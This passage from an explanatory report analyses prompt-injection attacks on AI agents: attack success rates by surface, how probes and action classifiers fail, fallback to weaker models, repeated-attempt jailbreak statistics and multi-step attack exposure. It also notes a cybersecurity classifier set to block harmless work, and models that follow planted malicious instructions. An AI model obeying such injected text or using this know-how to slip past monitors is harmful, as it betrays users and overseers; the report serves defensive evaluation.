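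The third explanation is that an agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look innocent, such as repeated login attempts to guess someone else's password. In the browser study, the o1 models, both Claude models and Llama 3.1 refused most requests for harmful content, and most of their failures were on tasks where the harm came from the agent's actions.

But in these tests the user usually states the harmful goal at the start, such as breaking into someone's account, so the model doesn't have to infer it from its own clicks. Gupta and colleagues also found failures with a minimal harness that had no planning or memory, where a single tool call was enough to count as unsafe. A series of innocent steps can't explain those failures. That explanation would matter more if a user hid the goal and gave the agent one harmless-looking piece of the job at a time, which none of these studies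 tried.

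## Which kinds of agent are easiest to attack, and how much do safeguards help?

No one kind of agent is always the easiest to attack. In tests that Anthropic published in July 2026, three of four Claude models were most vulnerable as browser agents, and attacks on two of them succeeded about 30% of the time. The fourth was most vulnerable during computer use. In September, when the tests used a stronger attacker, every model tested was most vulnerable when coding. Anthropic's full set of safeguards stopped nearly all the browser attacks, but the smaller set it used in the coding and computer-use tests stopped far fewer.

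### Anthropic's tests by surface

Anthropic gives the attacker 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios in its coding test, or 8,000 per model, and 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios in its computer-use test, or 2,800. Both tests use Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. The browser test allows 10 attempts in each of 129 environments, or 1,290. Its attacks come from professional red-teamers, who break into systems so that the makers can fix them. The browser agent runs inside Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work.

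The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded with extended thinking on, meaning the model reasons at length before acting. The safeguards in the coding and computer-use tests are probes that scan what the agent's tools return. In the browser test, the safeguard is auto mode, which combines these probes with a check on the agent's actions.

| Model | Coding, no safeguards | Coding, probes | Computer use, no safeguards | Computer use, probes | Browser, no safeguards | Browser, auto mode |
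|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03 | 2.09 | 7.14 | 5.11 | 31.5 | 0.08 |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 29.7 | 0 |
| Opus 5 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 3.70 | 0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 2.25 | 1.46 | 0.93 | 0 |

A model's robustness on one surface is a poor guide to its robustness on others. Mythos 5 was about as robust as Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in coding, but attacks on it succeeded 66 times as often in the browser as in coding. Sonnet 5 had the lowest attack success rate of the four models in coding and in the browser, but in computer use its rate was about four times that of Opus 5.

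The comparison between models also depends on whether one counts attempts or environments. Opus 5's browser rate per attempt is four times Sonnet 5's, but attacks succeeded at least once in a similar number of environments, 11 for Opus 5 and nine for Sonnet 5. In the environments where each model was vulnerable, an average of about four in ten attempts worked against Opus 5 and just over one in ten against Sonnet 5. An attacker who can try only once would therefore do much better against Opus 5, while one who can keep trying would do about equally well against either.

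### Why the ranking of surfaces changes

Claude Opus 4.6 appeared harder to attack in coding than in computer use, in results VentureBeat reported in February 2026. No attack succeeded in a coding environment, even with 200 attempts and no safeguards. In computer use with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them, which would be 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14.

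By July, attacks on the newer Opus 4.8 succeeded about 7% of the time on both surfaces. Either the model had become worse at resisting attacks on coding agents or the attacks had become better. Better attacks can raise the rate substantially, as a later test showed. Gray Swan trained a new version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, then ran it on the same 40 coding scenarios. Anthropic published the results on September 1 in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1. The rate for Sonnet 5 with thinking rose from 0.3% to 19.47%, and the rates for the other three models were between 56.87% and 90.93%.

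All four models were now most vulnerable in coding, although neither the scenarios nor Sonnet 5 had changed. Anthropic didn't report a similar upgrade to the computer-use attacker. Attack success rates for computer use were 2.5% or less with thinking on, but they may be low partly because less work has gone into attacking that surface so far.

Anthropic calls the new coding test a stress test because the attacker trains on the scenarios it will later attack and gets 200 attempts at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know exactly how the target is set up, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. The 19.47% success rate is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to Sonnet 5's users. But it shows that the earlier 0.3% applied only to one attacker, and that a better attacker could succeed much more often.

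Attack success rates also depend on which models the attackers practiced on. Gray Swan trains its coding attacker against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged on the latest ones. The red-teamers' browser attacks also came from tests against an older model, Opus 4.7. A new model may do well on such tests partly because it differs from the one the attackers worked on. Similarity to Opus 4.7 could help explain why Opus 4.8, the next model in the same line, had the highest browser attack success rate in July. It doesn't explain why Mythos 5, which belongs to a different line, did almost as badly.

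A model's weakest surface on one test can be its strongest on another. Fable 5.1 did worst at computer use on Gray Swan's benchmark, a fixed set of attacks from public competitions. The chance that at least one of 15 attack attempts would succeed was 4.1% in computer use, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. Against Shade, computer use was Fable 5.1's best surface, where two of 2,800 attempts succeeded.

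Thinking also affects how often attacks succeed. Gray Swan discovered that tests labeled "without thinking" had let the Claude 5 models think, because the default setting had changed. As a result, Opus 5 appeared in July to do equally well at computer use either way. In the corrected September tests, attacks succeeded 0.18% of the time with thinking and 3.57% without it, or about 20 times as often. The stronger coding attacker, however, succeeded against Opus 5 slightly more often with thinking (90.93%) than without it (84.94%).

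The surfaces themselves may also differ. For example, an attacker's instruction may look less out of place in a coding agent's files, where setup steps and other instructions are common. But Anthropic's tests differ in their goals, attackers and numbers of attempts, so they are better for comparing models on one surface than for comparing surfaces.

### How probes and auto mode work

Suppose an agent is summarizing an inbox, and one email contains an instruction to forward private messages to a stranger. Anthropic's safeguards have two chances to stop the attack:

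1. The agent opens the email. Before the model acts on the text, a probe scans it and flags anything that looks like an injected instruction.
2. If the probe misses the instruction, the model may still ignore it. If the model obeys, it requests a tool call to forward the messages.
3. In auto mode, a classifier checks that call and blocks it if it looks dangerous. Otherwise the harness sends the messages.

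By September, auto mode was the default in Claude Code. Cowork runs the probes whether or not auto mode is on, so the rates in the "no safeguards" column don't apply to its users. Anthropic measured those rates with the probes off to see how the model does by itself.

Let $m$ be the share of attacks that succeed against the model with no safeguards, $p$ the share of those that the probe misses, and $c$ the share of the remaining ones that the classifier lets through. The overall success rate is then

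$$m \times p \times c.$$

This is true by definition, but $c$ may differ from the classifier's ordinary miss rate because it covers only attacks that got past the probe. Testers can measure each safeguard alone and multiply the miss rates only if the two safeguards fail independently.

Suppose 10,000 attacks would succeed against the model without safeguards, and the probe and the classifier would each miss 5% of them on their own. If their failures are independent, 500 attacks get past the probe, and 25 of those get past the classifier. But the 500 may have got past the probe because they look like an ordinary part of the user's task, and the actions they lead to may look ordinary too. If the classifier misses half of them, 250 attacks succeed, ten times as many as if the failures were independent.

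Anthropic argues that the safeguards fail independently because the probe checks incoming data and the classifier checks outgoing actions. This argument has some merit. An attacker can reword an email to get it past the probe, but stealing the messages still requires sending them somewhere, which the classifier can detect. However, some attacks need no suspicious action. If a planted apartment listing only makes the agent recommend the wrong apartment, the classifier has no dangerous tool call to block, and the probe is the only safeguard.

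The published rates don't show whether the safeguards are independent. Auto mode cut the browser rate for Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08%, so about one in 400 of the successful attacks remained. This could result from two independent safeguards that each missed 5% of attacks, or from a probe that missed 70% and a classifier that missed 0.35% of those. To distinguish these cases, testers would have to run the same attacks with no safeguards, with each safeguard alone and with both. For the browser, Anthropic reports results only with no safeguards and with both.

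### What the probes stop by themselves

In the July coding tests, the probes cut the number of successful attacks by about 70% for Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, but by only 9% for Mythos 5. In computer use, they cut successful attacks against Opus 4.8 by 28%. In September, they made no difference to attack success rates in computer use for Fable 5.1 or Opus 5 with thinking on, though so few attacks succeeded against those models that a moderate effect would have been hard to see. Anthropic doesn't explain why the probes helped less in computer use, but attacks in screenshots may be harder for a probe to recognize than attacks in text.

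On Sonnet 5, the probes' effect depended on the attacker. They removed 71% of the older coding attacker's successes but only 19% of the stronger attacker's, whose success rate fell from 19.47% to 15.76% of attempts. The stronger attacker's attacks that beat the model mostly beat the probes too. Multiplying the failure rates of the model and the safeguard is therefore misleading, because their failures are not independent.

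The probes also did little to stop an attacker who can keep trying. Against Sonnet 5, the stronger attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 coding scenarios with no safeguards and in 35 with the probes on.

### Browser safeguards since August 2025

Anthropic began a pilot of Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets the model operate a browser, in August 2025. Its announcement reported 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, in which attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. On four attack types specific to browsers, such as instructions hidden in a page's code, the new safeguards cut the rate from 35.7% to zero.

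A later test, which Anthropic published when it released Claude Opus 4.5 that November, used an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment. Anthropic compared the models alone, with the old safeguards and with improved ones:

| Model | Model alone | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
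| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The old safeguards stopped at most 22% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and only 5% for Opus 4.5. The improved safeguards stopped at least 80% for every model. Sonnet 4 with the improved safeguards was safer than Opus 4.5 without them, even though Opus 4.5 was much more robust on its own, so at that point better safeguards did more for browser users than a better model.

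Each table is useful for comparing the rates inside it, but much less useful for comparing these figures with the 2026 results. Without safeguards, browser attacks succeeded about four times as often against Opus 4.8 as against the older Opus 4.5, but the two models faced different attacks in different environments.

In the July 2026 tests, auto mode stopped every attack on Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5. The tests covered 129 environments and could have missed some weaknesses. If 2.3% of similar environments were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would include no vulnerable ones about 5% of the time.

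A bigger reason for caution is that the red-teamers had practiced on Opus 4.7 and couldn't revise their attacks after seeing how auto mode responded. The near-zero rates show that auto mode stops strong existing attacks, which matters a lot because many real attackers will reuse what already works. They are weaker evidence that it would stop an attacker who can practice against auto mode itself.

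Opus 4.8 was running the task in all three attacks that succeeded against auto mode in the July and September tests. Two were in July, one with thinking and one labeled as without thinking. The one in September was recorded against Fable 5, but Opus 4.8 had taken over the task by then. Three is a small number, but it suggests that the choice of model still matters when the safeguards are on. Anthropic manually reviewed the successful browser attacks from September and rated them all low severity.

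Later models have kept improving on at least some tests. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released in late September 2026, matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in its system card, but is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some cases. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, describes progress in Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper and faster model released in October. Anthropic also updated its strongest public line of models in November with Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, considers moderately more capable than its predecessor.

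### What the safeguards cost

A safeguard that blocked every action would reduce the attack success rate to zero but make the agent useless. To judge auto mode, a buyer would need to know how often it blocks legitimate actions and how often the agent still finishes the user's task. Anthropic's prompt injection results for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 include neither figure, so the zeros in the browser test show how well auto mode protected the agent but not how much it interfered with legitimate work.

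Anthropic is more open about the drawbacks of a different safeguard, the classifiers that look for dangerous cybersecurity requests. It set them to block some harmless or borderline work with Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking than its predecessors. It reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but the classifiers are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic again chose a wider safety margin, which it describes as temporary while it works on false alarms. It doesn't give a false-alarm rate in either summary.

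### When a safeguard brings in a weaker model

The cybersecurity classifiers also affect prompt injection. When one of them triggers on a request to Fable 5.1, Anthropic's system can send the request to the older Opus 4.8 instead. A similar classifier for biology sends requests to Opus 5. This is called a fallback, and it lets a user get an answer from a model that is less capable of causing serious harm. In September, Anthropic included fallbacks in all its prompt injection tests for the first time, so that the results would match what users experience.

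Against the older version of Shade, Anthropic's newest and most capable model, Fable 5.1, had an attack success rate of 9.26% in coding, about 30 times the 0.3% rate of the smaller Sonnet 5. The attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. But Opus 4.8 had answered 95% of the requests that received a valid answer. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests Opus 4.8 answered, and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

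The next table shows the two groups separately for each test of Fable 5.1 without probes or auto mode. The percentages marked "about" are calculated from Anthropic's published figures.

| Test | Share sent to an older model | Successes when an older model answered | Successes when Fable 5.1 answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 95% | 9.77% | 0 of 369 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | about 64% | about 89% | 0 of 2,826 |
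| Computer use | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Browser (110 environments) | 16% | 21, or about 12% | 8, or about 0.9% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | 23% | 1 of 1,653 | 4 of 5,471 |

In the browser test, 20 of the 21 successful attacks after a fallback were against Opus 4.8 and one was against Opus 5. The overall attack success rate was 2.64%, but it would have been about a third of that without the attempts that fell back.

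Results from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, help to confirm that the fallback caused the high coding rate. In July, Anthropic tested the model as Mythos 5 without fallback, and 0.45% of the coding attacks succeeded. In September, Anthropic tested it as Fable 5 with fallback, and 9.70% succeeded. Opus 4.8 answered 99% of the requests in the September test, so this was in effect another test of Opus 4.8.

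When the tests included fallback, Opus 5's attack success rate also rose, from 0.56% to 2.68%, and the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack rose from 13 to 27. Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests made to Opus 5. Sonnet 5 had no fallbacks, and its rate with thinking stayed at 0.3%, so it is unlikely that the test itself had become harder.

The zeros for Fable 5.1 are less conclusive than they look because the model answered only requests that got past the classifier, which aren't a random sample. If the most dangerous attacks are also the most likely to trigger the classifier, Fable 5.1 was left with attacks that were easier to resist. Even for a random sample, zero successes in 369 attempts would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.8%. The 2,826 attempts by the stronger attacker lower that limit to about 0.1%, but they have the same selection problem.

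Fallback also doesn't explain every high rate. With the stronger coding attacker, attacks in Fable 5.1's test succeeded only when Opus 4.8 handled them as the fallback. Opus 5 and Fable 5 also failed to resist some attacks that they handled themselves, so fallback explains only part of Opus 5's 90.93% rate.

Anthropic doesn't explain what set off the classifier in these tests. The attack text may have done so, because an instruction to steal passwords or run a suspicious command can resemble a request for help with hacking. If so, the attack itself could cause the system to replace a robust model with one that is easier to fool. The coding tasks could also have triggered the classifier. On Gray Swan's benchmark, about half of the coding runs with Fable 5.1 fell back, compared with fewer than 10% in computer use and tool use.

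That benchmark also shows that falling back to an older model doesn't always make attacks more likely to succeed. Attacks succeeded 0.06% of the time when an older model answered and 0.07% when Fable 5.1 did. Fable 5 fell back on 60% of runs, and the attack success rate was 1.13% in those runs and 1.43% in the others. A fallback increases the risk only when the attacks work better on the older model. Shade had trained against earlier Claude models, which may have made Opus 4.8 an especially easy target for it.

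In coding, probes recovered much of the lost protection, cutting Fable 5.1's attack success rate from 9.26% to 2.05% against the older attacker and from 56.87% to 12.80% against the stronger one. With repeated attempts, however, the stronger attacker still broke 36 of 40 scenarios, down from 38. Anthropic says it is working on how the different classifiers interact.

Anthropic had noticed a similar side effect in its wider safety tests, where Opus 5 with fallback to Opus 4.8 behaved slightly worse on some measures than Opus 5 alone. It still judged the combination safer overall because Opus 4.8 is less capable. That argument works when the user is the attacker and wants help with something dangerous, but it is much weaker for prompt injection, where the attacker may only want to read someone's email, which Opus 4.8 can do.

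Someone choosing an agent can't tell what was tested from the model's name alone. An attack success rate is useful only if it is reported with which safeguards were on, how often another model answered, and how well that model resisted the attacks.

### What other developers publish by surface

In February 2026, VentureBeat's report on Opus 4.6 presented Anthropic as the only AI developer that published attack success rates broken down by surface, number of attempts and safeguards. OpenAI has since published many more rates, but its categories don't correspond exactly to Anthropic's coding, computer-use and browser tests. For example, OpenAI's function-calling results can't be compared with Fable 5.1's 0.0% for tool use on Gray Swan's benchmark, because the attacks are different.

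Anthropic's system cards give some figures for Google and Meta models on that same benchmark, which covers coding, tool use and computer use. In July, Anthropic reported that an attacker had a 16.5% chance of breaking Meta's Muse Spark within 15 attempts. In September, it reported 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash on an expanded version with more attacks. Both figures combine all three areas, so they don't show how well either model resists attacks in just one, such as coding.

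The combined figures can also cover different surfaces for different models. Gray Swan didn't test Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 on computer use, which was Fable 5.1's weakest surface on the benchmark. If Qwen is weak there too, its combined rate makes it look safer than it is. The comparison may also be uneven because Gray Swan tested the Claude models without any protection specific to prompt injection, but reached the other companies' models through their public services, which may have included some.

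## How fast does the success rate rise with repeated attempts?

The success rate usually rises quickly over the first few attempts and then levels off. In a test Anthropic published in November 2025, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63.0% within 100. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, attacks would have succeeded in about 99% of them within 100 attempts. The actual rate was much lower because attacks succeed easily in some scenarios and almost never in others.

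### Calculating success within k attempts

Suppose each attempt on a scenario succeeds with probability $p$, and no attempt affects another. All $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

At $p = 2\%$, that is 18% within ten attempts and 87% within 100.

Testers don't know $p$. They have a record of $n$ attempts, of which $c$ succeeded. Putting $c/n$ into the formula gives a result that is too low on average. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, point to an estimator from 2021, by Chen and colleagues, that avoids this bias:

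$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible selections of $k$ recorded attempts that contain no success. If one of ten attempts succeeded, a random five of the ten have a 50% chance of including it, so the estimator gives 50%. The simpler formula, with $p = 10\%$, gives 41%. Testers calculate the estimate for each scenario and then average over scenarios. They can't use it when $k$ is larger than $n$, so they can't directly estimate the success rate over 100 attempts from ten recorded ones.

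The estimator describes the recorded attempts exactly, but *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that it describes an attacker's chances only if the attack text or the target's response varies between attempts. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, sending it one fixed text 100 times amounts to a single attempt. The paper recommends checking for variation by dividing the number of distinct responses by the number of attempts. In its main tests, this ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00.

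### The Claude Opus 4.5 curve

Gray Swan ran the November 2025 test with attacks from a public competition, choosing ones that had worked on several models. *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the chart from Anthropic's announcement, which covers five models. The "if equal" columns below show what the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate if every scenario is equally vulnerable. All figures are percentages.

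| Model | 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 10, if equal | Within 100 | Within 100, if equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5 | 60.7 | 74 | 92.0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6 | 58.2 | 74 | 87.8 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3 | 51.1 | 58 | 85.6 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3 | 41.9 | 53 | 72.4 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 33.6 | 38 | 63.0 | 99 |

Attacks succeeded less often against every model than the formula predicts, and the gap for Opus 4.5 is widest at 100 attempts. This can happen if some scenarios never break, because the success rate then can't rise above the share that do. For example, if 63% of scenarios break on 7.5% of attempts and the rest never break, the success rate is 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after 100, almost exactly the published rates.

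The real scenarios probably don't fall into two distinct groups, and other mixes would fit the three data points equally well. But any mix that fits well must include a large share of scenarios that these attacks rarely break. Those scenarios aren't necessarily safe, because the attacks came from a fixed collection and a new kind of attack might work where all of them failed.

The 63% probably also includes attacks other than instructions hidden in web pages and emails. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 has two charts of this benchmark, one for indirect injection alone and one that adds direct injection and jailbreaks, which raised the rates for every model. Three months later, after correcting some grading errors, Anthropic gave Opus 4.5's rate for indirect injection as 16.5% within 100 attempts. Despite the change in grading, the size of the difference suggests that the 63% comes from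 the combined chart. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gave the 63% alongside a warning about agents, without separating indirect injection from the other attacks. The chance that planted text would hijack an agent within 100 attempts was probably much lower than 63%.

### Concentration in later tests

The tests of Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 show the same pattern for indirect injection alone. If all 40 coding scenarios had been equally vulnerable, the attacker would have broken about 27 of them instead of 13. The table gives the same comparison for other tests Anthropic ran with extended thinking on and no safeguards.

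| Model and surface | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken, if equal | Scenarios actually broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, coding | 200 | 0.56% | 27 of 40 | 13 |
| Opus 5, computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 9 of 14 | 1 |
| Opus 5, browser | 10 | 3.70% | 41 of 129 | 11 |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 10 | 31.5% | 126 of 129 | 81 |
| Sonnet 5, browser | 10 | 0.93% | 12 of 129 | 9 |

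Sonnet 5 is the exception. The 12 browser attacks that succeeded against it were spread over nine environments, close to what chance would produce, so a low success rate doesn't always come from a few vulnerable environments.

Some of the 27 coding scenarios in which no attack on Opus 5 succeeded may be only slightly harder to break than the other 13. The attacker succeeded about 45 times in those 13, or three to four times per 200 attempts. A scenario with a true success rate of 1% would have no successes in 200 attempts about 13% of the time. The contrast between broken and unbroken scenarios is sharper in computer use, where all 2,600 attempts on the 13 unbroken scenarios failed.

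Some of this clustering could also come from attempts that resemble each other. Near-copies of one text tend to succeed or fail together, so an attacker who sends many of them will succeed in fewer scenarios than the formula predicts, even if all the scenarios are equally vulnerable. Anthropic's totals don't show how much of the clustering comes from similar attempts and how much from real differences between scenarios. Either way, the single-attempt rate alone poorly predicts what a persistent attacker will achieve.

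### Best-of-N jailbreaking

Much of the research on repeated attempts is about jailbreaking chatbots. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested 159 harmful requests, sending each one up to 10,000 times with small random changes to its spelling and capitalization. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the unchanged requests succeeded 0.6% of the time. With the random changes, 41% of the requests succeeded within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. Luck played a large part, since a prompt that had worked once worked again only about 20% of the time.

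For many models, the success rate after $N$ attempts roughly followed a power law:

$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = aN^{-b}.$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the attack. The two rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply a $b$ of about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in attempts divides the left side by about 1.9. On that curve, the success rate is about 62% after 1,000 attempts and would reach about 88% after 100,000. The rate keeps rising, but each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. Hughes and colleagues predicted the success rate of text attacks at 10,000 attempts from the first 1,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

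The power law was puzzling because the formula for a single request gives a much faster rise. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the two are compatible. Each request does follow the formula, so the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially. But requests differ in difficulty, and after many attempts those that have not yet succeeded are mostly the hardest, so the overall success rate rises more slowly.

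A small example shows how much this matters. If every request has a 50% chance of succeeding on each attempt, about one in 1,000 is still unbroken after ten attempts. Now suppose the chances are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The average is still 50%, but the share left unbroken after $k$ attempts is

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1},$$

which is 9% after ten attempts and 1% after 100. In general, Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the power law appears when the density of requests with a very small $p$ is proportional to $p^{b-1}$. The smaller $b$ is, the more of the requests are nearly unbreakable and the more slowly the success rate rises. Llama 3 8B didn't follow the power law, and its rate rose faster. Every request broke within the budget, so there was no group of very hard ones to slow the curve.

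Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a forecasting method. They describe the spread of difficulty with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for probabilities. Its parameter $\alpha$ plays the role of $b$. If $A_n$ is the measured success rate within $n$ attempts, the forecast for a larger number $N$ is

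$$A_N \approx 1-(1-A_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

If the success rate within 100 attempts is 60% and $\alpha$ is 0.3, the forecast success rate within 1,000 attempts is 80%. In tests, forecasts for 1,000 attempts based on the first 100 were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that the power law is exact. In tests on five open-weight models, the exponent $b$ drifted upward as the number of attempts grew, so a forecast with a fixed exponent would understate the risk at very large numbers of attempts. Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were also too low for the models on which attacks eventually succeeded most often. Most of Biroli's attacks added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which users of a closed product can't do, but a test with character changes gave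 the same general pattern.

### Evidence from agents

None of these four studies attacked an agent, and the Opus 4.5 curve suggests that their formulas may not apply to agents. A beta distribution chosen to match the attack success rates against that model at one and ten attempts predicts about 85% within 100 attempts, but the actual rate was 63%. The gap suggests that the hard scenarios form a more distinct group, or that a fixed collection of attacks ran out of new approaches, which doesn't happen in the same way with random spelling changes.

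Agent tests from 2025 and 2026 often give rates at only two or three values of $k$, too few to show the shape of the curve. *LoopTrap* (2026) gives more detail for an attack that keeps an agent working after it should have stopped. The attack succeeded in 79% of cases within five rounds and 86.3% by the sixteenth, when the rate levelled off. If every case had been equally vulnerable, the rate would have reached about 99% by then. The attacker also learned from its failures, which should have made later rounds more effective, so the remaining cases were probably much harder.

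*IterInject* (2026), which also revises its attacks after each failure, reports the number of attempts needed for the first success. Against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the attacker succeeded in 237 of 248 cases, after an average of 1.6 attempts. Against GLM-5.1, it succeeded in only 86, after an average of 6.2 attempts. These averages exclude the cases where every attempt failed, so they make GLM-5.1 look easier to attack than it was. A tester who reports the average number of attempts also needs to report how many cases had no successful attack.

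### Which k matters

The relevant number of attempts depends on how the attack reaches the model. Someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot can retry cheaply. Hughes and colleagues estimated that 100 attempts per request on GPT-4o cost $9 and succeeded on half of the requests. For this attacker, success within 100 or even 10,000 attempts is a realistic measure, unless the provider notices and closes the account.

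An attacker who emails one company's agent has to get each new attempt in front of it, and every failure may alert someone. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and each failure has a probability $d$ of ending the campaign through detection. The attacker's overall chance of success is

$$\frac{p}{p+d-pd}.$$

If $p$ is 1% and nobody is watching, the attacker eventually succeeds. If each failure has a 5% chance of being detected, the attacker's overall chance of success falls to 17%, and if detection is 50% likely, it falls to 2%. Monitoring can therefore greatly reduce the risk even if the model is no harder to fool. It helps less against an attacker who can practice on a private copy of the same agent and send only the attack that worked.

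When an attacker plants text on a public page, thousands of agents may each read it once. Anthropic warns that a single text can compromise any agent that processes it, without the attacker choosing a target. Each user's risk is then the single-attempt rate. At 0.2%, that risk is one in 500, but the attacker can expect to compromise 20 of 10,000 agents.

An average success rate of 0.2% can hide large differences between planted texts. For example, one text in 50 might work 10% of the time and the other 49 never. If 10,000 agents read each attacker's text, most attackers would get no victims and a few would get about 1,000 each. The formula for independent attempts would be badly wrong for a single text, because all 10,000 agents read the same words. To estimate the worst case, testers need each text's success rate across many runs as well as the average over all texts. They need a separate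 calculation for an agent that reads several planted texts during one long task, or for an attacker who tries several techniques.

### Why a rate needs its k

A 4.7% success rate for single attempts doesn't determine the success rate within 100 attempts. The rate stays at 4.7% if the same 4.7% of scenarios break every time and the rest never do, but it rises to 99% if all scenarios are equally vulnerable. Any value in between is possible, so there is no general way to convert the rate at one number of attempts $k$ into the rate at another.

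The 1.4% rate for Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards in the November 2025 browser test is a share of all the attacks the model encountered, though it can be mistaken for the chance that an attacker with 100 attempts succeeds at least once. Anthropic reported both measures for a later version of the test, which allowed ten attempts per scenario. Against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking and no safeguards, 6.40% of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 18.77% of scenarios.

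The number of attempts can also change which attack looks more dangerous. Feng and colleagues found that, against GPT-4.1-mini, making random changes to the text of a jailbreak did worse on a single attempt than ADV-LLM, a more sophisticated method, but overtook it by the fifteenth. A test of single attempts would therefore rank the two methods incorrectly for an attacker who keeps trying.

The measured benefit of a safeguard also depends on the number of attempts, $k$, as with the coding probes on Sonnet 5. In computer use, Anthropic found that safeguards cut the single-attempt success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking from 14.2% to 9.1%. Within 200 attempts, however, the attacker succeeded in 13 of 14 scenarios with safeguards and 12 of 14 without them.

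Comparisons over time have the same problem. In 2026 Anthropic replaced the benchmark behind the Opus 4.5 curve because its newer models had nearly reached the best possible score. The new one reports success within one, ten and 15 attempts instead of one, ten and 100. Opus 5's score of 2.0% within 15 attempts is not directly comparable with Opus 4.5's 63%, because the number of attempts, the scenarios and the attacks all changed, and the new benchmark covers only indirect injection.

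Comparisons between models are safer within the new benchmark, though the size of the gap still depends on the number of attempts, $k$. Anthropic reports that a single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, about 15 times the rate against Opus 5 (0.2%). Within 15 attempts, Sol's rate reached 20.0%. That was ten times Opus 5's rate, which was still lower than Sol's rate on a single attempt.

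An attacker who builds on the model's earlier replies in a conversation is using a different method from one who starts afresh with each attempt. In a test by the security company Promptfoo, the jailbreak rate for GPT-5.2 rose from 4.3% to 78.5% in conversations of several turns. VentureBeat cites this as evidence of what persistence achieves, but the increase could come from the method, from the extra chances to succeed, or from both.

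## Why do tasks of many steps give attackers more openings?

On a long task, an agent reads more text that an attacker could have written and has more ways to act on it. An agent that reads 30 web pages runs roughly 30 times the risk of one that reads a single page, even if the model resists each attack equally well. Instructions the agent reads early can also affect later steps. An attacker can split a harmful job into harmless-looking pieces, and people check fewer of the individual steps. Agents sometimes notice an attack partway through. Older agents also often failed to finish the attacker's task, but newer models almost never fail this way in tests of computer-use agents.

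### Reading, following and completing

Suppose someone posts a forum comment telling agents to upload a private file. The comment does harm only if an agent opens the page, starts doing what the comment asks and manages to upload the file. Let $r$ be the chance that the agent reads the text, $f$ the chance that it follows the text once it has read it, and $c$ the chance that it then completes the harmful action. The overall risk is

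$$r \times f \times c.$$

Most tests leave out $r$. In Anthropic's 2026 browser test, the agent always sees the attack, and OpenAI's indirect test allows GPT-Red one message per scenario, so neither measures how many attacks an agent would encounter over a long task.

In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) measured how often agents began following an attacker's instructions separately from how often they completed the attack. They tested browser agents on copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site for software projects, with the attacker's text planted in a post or an issue. The first rate is the share of runs in which a model judged that the agent had turned from the user's task to the attacker's. The second, stricter rate is the share in which a program found that the attacker had achieved the intended result.

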